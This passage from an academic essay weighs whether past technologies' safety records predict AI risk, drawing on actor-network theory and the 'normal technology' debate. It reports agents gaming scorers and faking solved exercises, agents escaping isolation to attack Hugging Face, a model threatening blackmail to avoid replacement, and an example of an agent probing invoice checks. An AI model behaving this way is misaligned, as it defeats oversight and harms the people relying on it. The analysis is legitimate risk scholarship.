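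A sceptic can reply that the agents only found new means to an old end. A sat-nav that sends a driver down a side street still has the same destination. If training had already disposed the agents to get a passing score by any route, then learning about the scorer served that existing goal. The reasons they gave fit this reading. Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, says in a summary published under the same title that the most common reason for joining was to learn how to trick or tamper with the scorer. Others wanted solutions to particular exercises or access to shared resources. They seldom seemed to want to deceive people.

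Some agents risked failing their own exercises to gather information for the rest. This fits the sceptic's reading less well, because it would be odd behaviour for an agent pursuing only its own score. The agents may have been pursuing passing scores for the whole group, or they may have picked up habits of cooperation from human writing. METR's evidence does not settle which, but in either case nobody had asked them to put the group first.

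Pickering's history of the bubble chamber contains the same ambiguity. Glaser gave up cosmic rays for the accelerator, and Pickering counts this as a change of goal. But Glaser wanted above all to go on working in peace with a small group, and he chose xenon because he hoped it would let him. Described this way, he too kept his goal and changed only how he pursued it. If his move still counts as setting a new goal, it is hard to deny that agents also set one when they gave up solving an exercise and tried to make it look solved. The agents' underlying dispositions came from training, but that is no objection, since Glaser took his idea of a detector from the cloud chambers he had used as a student.

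Researchers could narrow the disagreement by giving agents an impossible exercise and making it clear that nobody will score the result. If the agents still tried to make the exercise look solved, they could not be pursuing the score. If they reported that it was impossible and stopped, that would support the sceptic's reading.

On present evidence, some AI systems meet Pickering's criterion as he stated it in 1993, at least for goals that arise during a task. They construct goals that refer to future states and work to bring those states about. Pickering saw no reason to believe that televisions do this. It is less certain that AI systems replace the goal they started with. Glaser eventually left physics for molecular biology, but neither METR nor Apollo Research describes an AI system that dropped its assignment and took up an unrelated one.

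## Whether treating people and things alike makes past technologies a guide to AI

The reply to Harari was that all artifacts act, so acting is nothing new in AI, and the history of technology therefore remains a fair guide to AI. This argument works only if "act" means the same thing throughout. Now that we have separate tests for having effects, pursuing goals and adapting, we can check the argument by replacing "act" with a more definite verb at each step.

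If acting means making a difference, the first two lines are true, since a loom, a kerb and a chatbot all make a difference to something. But the third line doesn't follow. Harari set AI apart because it makes decisions and changes by itself, not because it has effects, so pointing out that kerbs have effects too doesn't answer him.

Suppose instead that acting means pursuing a goal. The second line would then be a reply to Harari, but the first would be false, because looms, hinges and spring door closers don't pursue goals, even though thermostats and sat-navs do. If acting means adapting, the first line is even further from the truth, because machines like Ashby's homeostat were rare. The argument looks sound because readers accept the first line in the thin sense of "act" and the last line in a richer one, a fault philosophers call equivocation.

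Whether something acts in the richer senses matters because it affects how well past harm predicts future harm. A lightning conductor protects a church as well in its fiftieth year as in its first, because lightning doesn't learn about conductors. An insurer can count how many churches with conductors burned down in one year and expect a similar number the next. But a rat that survives a poisoned bait avoids that bait afterwards, so a poison that cleared most barns last year may clear fewer this year. Past damage is therefore a better guide to future damage for lightning than for rats, even if lightning does more damage.

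### If agency comes in degrees

A defender of the reply can drop the word "all" and say that agency comes in degrees. The computer scientist Joyce Chai and the philosopher Peter Railton write in *Agency in Humans and AI* that AI development increasingly draws on systems' capacity to exercise "some degree of agency". If thermostats have a little agency and homing missiles have more, AI is further along the same scale, and the history of those earlier machines is still relevant.

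A simple formula shows how much this helps. The rule of succession, which Pierre-Simon Laplace devised in the eighteenth century, estimates the chance that the next case will turn out a certain way:

chance of a catastrophe = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

Here n is the number of past technologies and s is the number that ended in catastrophe. The formula assumes that all the technologies, including the next one, share an unknown rate of catastrophe, and that the forecaster initially considers every rate from 0 to 100 per cent equally likely. If the rate is p, the chance of n technologies in a row without a catastrophe is (1 − p)ⁿ. After such a run, the forecaster averages the possible rates, weighting each by that chance, and gets 1/(n + 2).

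Suppose that 100 technologies changed how people lived and none caused a catastrophe. The formula gives a probability of 1/102, or about 1 per cent, that the next one will. Now suppose that only three of the 100 pursued goals, and the forecaster counts only those. The probability rises to 1/5, or 20 per cent.

These counts are invented. The estimate rises because the forecaster has less evidence, not because she has seen signs of danger, since none of the three technologies caused a catastrophe either. With no cases, the formula would give 50 per cent, which is the average of all the rates she started with. Someone who began as confident as if she had already seen 98 safe technologies would start at 1 per cent and still be at about 1 per cent after three more. Three cases are too few to bring the two forecasters' estimates close together.

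If agency comes in degrees, the forecaster should give the other 97 technologies some weight instead of none. A rough way to do this is to count each of them as a fraction of a case:

| Weight of each of the 97 technologies without goals | Total cases, with the other three counted in full | Estimate for the next technology |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 | 1% |
| 1/2 | 51.5 | 2% |
| 1/10 | 12.7 | 7% |
| 1/100 | 3.97 | 17% |
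| 0 | 3 | 20% |

The two sides would then disagree about how much weight to give each past technology, instead of which ones belong in the class. The formula can't settle this, because it works only if all the cases share one rate, and the two sides disagree about whether looms share a rate with AI. Timaite and Castelle would object to any such weights, since they deny that agency is a quantity an individual system has. But a forecaster can compare machines on something narrower, such as how many ways each has of getting past a safeguard. Looms and steam engines, which make up most of the past cases, have none.

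A difference of degree can also be decisive. A lump of enriched uranium just above the critical mass can sustain a chain reaction, while a slightly smaller one can't. Years of safe experience with smaller lumps would not show what the larger one would do. Nobody knows whether agency has a threshold like this, but calling it a matter of degree doesn't rule one out.

### What a system needs in order to act

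The defender's better reply is that even a system that pursues goals can do nothing without data centres, electricity, passwords, permissions and people, all of which have a history. Latour made a similar point about the B-52. The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also make it, without drawing on ANT. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they argue that many of the limits on an AI system's power lie outside the system, so it can't remove them by improving its own design.

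To pay a false invoice, a software agent in a company's accounts department would need a login, an amount below the payment limit, and a second person's approval. The company may know roughly how often staff leave passwords in shared files and how often the second person approves a payment without reading it. These figures come from years before anyone used AI, but they are plainly relevant to whether the agent would succeed.

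Checks that are good enough for honest mistakes are less reliable against something that looks for weak points. Suppose a second person reviews invoices and misses one bad one in a hundred. An agent that submits 100 differently worded versions of the same false invoice has a 63 per cent chance of getting at least one through, if each check is independent of the others. A real employee would probably grow suspicious long before the hundredth, which is a good reason to keep a person in that role. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face likewise found a way past their isolation.

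The most useful record is therefore how well safeguards have held up against deliberate attempts to beat them. Until recently, nearly all such attempts came from people, such as embezzlers, burglars and hackers. Anyone who defends the old reference class by treating people and things alike has no reason to fill it with things and leave these people out. A class that included embezzlers, spies and mutinous soldiers would be large enough to give reliable base rates, but those rates would be much less reassuring than the rates for looms.

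### Disasters in the record

Treating people and things alike doesn't favour optimism, even if the reference class contains only machines. If artifacts have always acted, a boiler explosion is a case of people failing to contain an artifact that acts, and so are the chemical plant explosions that Pickering describes. If 10 of the 100 invented technologies had ended in disaster, the formula would put the chance of disaster at 11/102, or about 11 per cent.

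The number of recorded deaths is the same whether people attribute an explosion to a failure of containment or to a careless stoker. But those who blame the stoker might expect better training to end explosions, while those who think matter will always surprise its users expect some to continue however well stokers are trained.

How well past technologies can guide us on AI also depends on what counts as a catastrophe. Explosions that kill dozens of people are common enough for us to estimate a base rate. A disaster that killed everyone could not appear in the record, because nobody would be left to write it down. Survivors will always count zero such disasters, whether they were safe or lucky, so the count is weak evidence of how likely one is.

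### Whether actor-network theory can forecast

A base rate is useful only if the next case resembles the earlier ones, and researchers using ANT can't assume this in advance. They have to trace what each actor does, which is impossible for events that haven't happened yet. So a researcher who follows the method strictly has no grounds for saying whether AI will behave like earlier technologies.

Scholars who have recently applied ANT to AI have come to different conclusions. For *Reassembling Agency*, Francis Lee drew on more than a decade of fieldwork in the biosciences. Some scientists study a few specimens closely, such as one group that amputated animals' limbs and photographed the regrowth every day. Other laboratories handle too many samples for anyone to know each one, so they rely on algorithms to remove noise and make the samples comparable. A laboratory that borrows an algorithm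 also adopts choices that somebody made elsewhere. Lee sees AI as a continuation of such practices rather than a break with them.

This is good evidence about how scientists divide judgement between themselves and their instruments. It has little bearing on agents that write and carry out their own plans, because data-cleaning software does neither.

Mitew, in *Eldritch Agency*, uses ANT together with other theories to reach nearly the opposite conclusion. His case is Truth Terminal, a chatbot with its own social media account. He calls it a quasi-agent and thinks it fits neither the view of AI as a tool nor that of AI as a threat to human existence. In his account, its agency emerges from a network of people and things, but its strategic adaptation and resistance to containment call for a new way of thinking about such systems.

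*From apocalyptic dystopia to banal reality* (2026), an article in *Thesis Eleven*, deals directly with AI risk, beginning with the fear that AI will seek power. The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in 2012 that a superintelligent agent would have reason to acquire resources because they help with almost any final goal. The article finds that such accounts resemble old stories of gods and demons. It proposes a more modest definition of power-seeking, in which a nonhuman actor seeks power if it tends to extend its current activities in ways that would later give it more ability to act or more control over others.

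The article argues that chatbots seek power in this sense. Their developers expect progress to come from more data and computing power, so this approach depends on people continuing to use chatbots. Chatbots flatter their users, remember earlier conversations and let people choose the chatbot's name and voice, which encourages people to come back and supply more data. The article concludes that researchers should study these everyday effects and ask whether the promised benefits are real.

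The article also departs from Latour's strict demand for traces, because power-seeking concerns a future that has left none. This change is sensible for anyone who wants to discuss risk, but the article's definition of power-seeking is very wide. It counts missiles, tanks and even draft laws among the things that can seek power, which gives "seek" the same problem as "act". If flattery stopped keeping users, a company would notice and train its chatbot differently. If parliament cut a tank's budget, the tank would do nothing, though the ministry might well look for the money elsewhere.

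The article is also sceptical about a test in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal an engineer's affair to avoid being replaced. It objects that the test left the model only two options, blackmail or accepting replacement. That is a good reason not to infer how often a model would do this in ordinary use. The article also objects that the model had learned to produce such words from human writing about blackmail. This is less important for safety, because a system that can send email could deliver the threat whether or not it had a motive.

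Bareis and Ackerl argue that the story of catastrophic AI is already influencing policy and narrowing later political choices. They may be right even if the danger is real, since a true warning can also serve somebody's interests.

ANT could still help forecasters by giving them a list of things to inspect, though not a probability. Someone who traced, link by link, how the agents reached Hugging Face would learn which barriers held and which failed, and could check the same barriers elsewhere.

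### Large models as libraries and markets

Other scholars also look to history for guidance about AI, but for a different reason. They say that AI isn't an agent in the sense that worries people, rather than that it acts as everything else does.

*Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues, 2025) compares the models behind chatbots with writing, print, markets and bureaucracies. All of these let people use information that others have gathered, usually in simplified form. A baker who sees the price of flour rise can buy less without knowing whether a harvest failed or a mill burned down. A large model similarly condenses a vast body of human writing, so someone who asks a chatbot for a cover letter is indirectly using what thousands of earlier job applicants wrote.

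On this account, agents perceive and act on a changing world, build models of it, revise them as evidence comes in, and then set new goals. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial system could do this one day, but they hold that large models are fundamentally different and that making them bigger won't change this. Henry Farrell gives one reason in *Large language models are cultural technologies. What might that mean?* (2025). Children learn by trying things out, while a language model has only the text that people wrote after doing so.

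This argument avoids the equivocation because it uses "agent" in a sense that is relevant to danger. Its weakness is that it describes only a model on its own. An agent built on a model gets results back from the world and can try something else, as the Hugging Face agents did.

Farrell and Cosma Shalizi, a statistician who also worked on the 2025 article, still hold their view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), they call it a category error to regard large models as self-motivated agents in the making. They add that language models are not optimisers and tend to become "hot messes" as they go on reasoning. That may be true of many long tasks, but it is hard to reconcile with hundreds of agents that kept up an attack for several days.

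A social technology can behave like an agent. In *Understanding AI as a social technology* (2025), Farrell quotes an older essay in which Shalizi described an implacable "drive" to expand in markets and bureaucracies. Shalizi avoided the word "purpose" because he thought it too human for something so strange. But when a ministry loses one source of money, the people in it look for another and often find one. In that respect, bureaucracies are more like AI agents than looms are.

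The comparison isn't reassuring. Farrell and Shalizi recall that provincial officials in Maoist China exaggerated harvests, the central authorities took grain based on these figures, and more than 30 million people starved. The harm came from the government's reliance on a summary that left out what mattered most, rather than from a machine turning against people. They worry that officials who rely on language models will develop blind spots too.

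### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor regard AI as a tool that people can and should keep under control, and they reject the idea that it is an agent in determining its own future. They also count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" does not mean unimportant.

Their main argument is that each stage of technological change takes time. Researchers first invent a method, then companies build products with it, then people adopt the products, and finally organisations change how they work. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they rearranged whole factories around production lines, and nearly 40 years passed after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station before the benefits showed up in productivity figures. Safety slows the process further.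 AlphaZero, a program that learns board games by playing against itself, mastered chess in a few hours, while self-driving cars took more than two decades to develop because their mistakes can kill people.

In their guide, Narayanan and Kapoor make a separate argument about safety. They say that people don't need to give AI systems the right goals because people can control the systems from outside, which "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They point out that a reader can accept their argument about speed and reject the one about control. They also say that they are not sorting technologies into normal and abnormal ones, so their case depends on a claim about causes rather than a base rate. The claim is that AI does good or harm when people deploy it, which gives people many chances to intervene.

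In the AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, Scott Alexander, who helped write the forecast *AI 2027*, rejects the arguments that advanced AI will spread slowly and that controlling it is enough even if it lacks the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that he mostly talks past them because the two sides understand the effects of technology so differently.

The objection about control is the more serious one. If a system does not search for ways round a control, the control works like a lightning conductor, and its record will remain a good guide. If the system does search, the control is more like rat poison, and its record is a weaker guide. The attack on Hugging Face also began during a test, with a model OpenAI was using internally, so the harm came before any public release. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that accidents of this size are normal in the history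 of powerful technologies. That reply is fair, but it abandons the claim that harm comes only after deployment.

The journalist Derek Thompson accepts Kapoor and Narayanan's view of the economy but not their view of risk. In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, Thompson (2026) asks whether AI is normal. In their summary, he answers that AI differs from earlier technologies because it develops abilities that even its makers don't foresee, and that this justifies extraordinary government measures.

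The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (2026) grants that slow adoption offers no protection against misuse, because an attacker doesn't have to reorganise a company before doing harm. The outcome depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a new ability. The paper's main precedent is the computer worm, a program that copies itself from one machine to the next. Worms caused billions of dollars of damage, and for a short time teenagers could bring down leading websites. Software companies responded by paying people to report flaws, testing their products automatically and releasing fixes faster, and governments did not restrict access to computers.

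Worms are a much better precedent than looms or dynamos, because human attackers were looking for ways in and changed their methods when defenders closed one. The defenders mostly recovered, but they were repairing flaws that people had found, often over weeks or months, and Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time. Their defenders can learn from the history of worms what to repair and whom to pay for finding flaws, but not how much time they will have if the attacker is a system that tries another way in within minutes.
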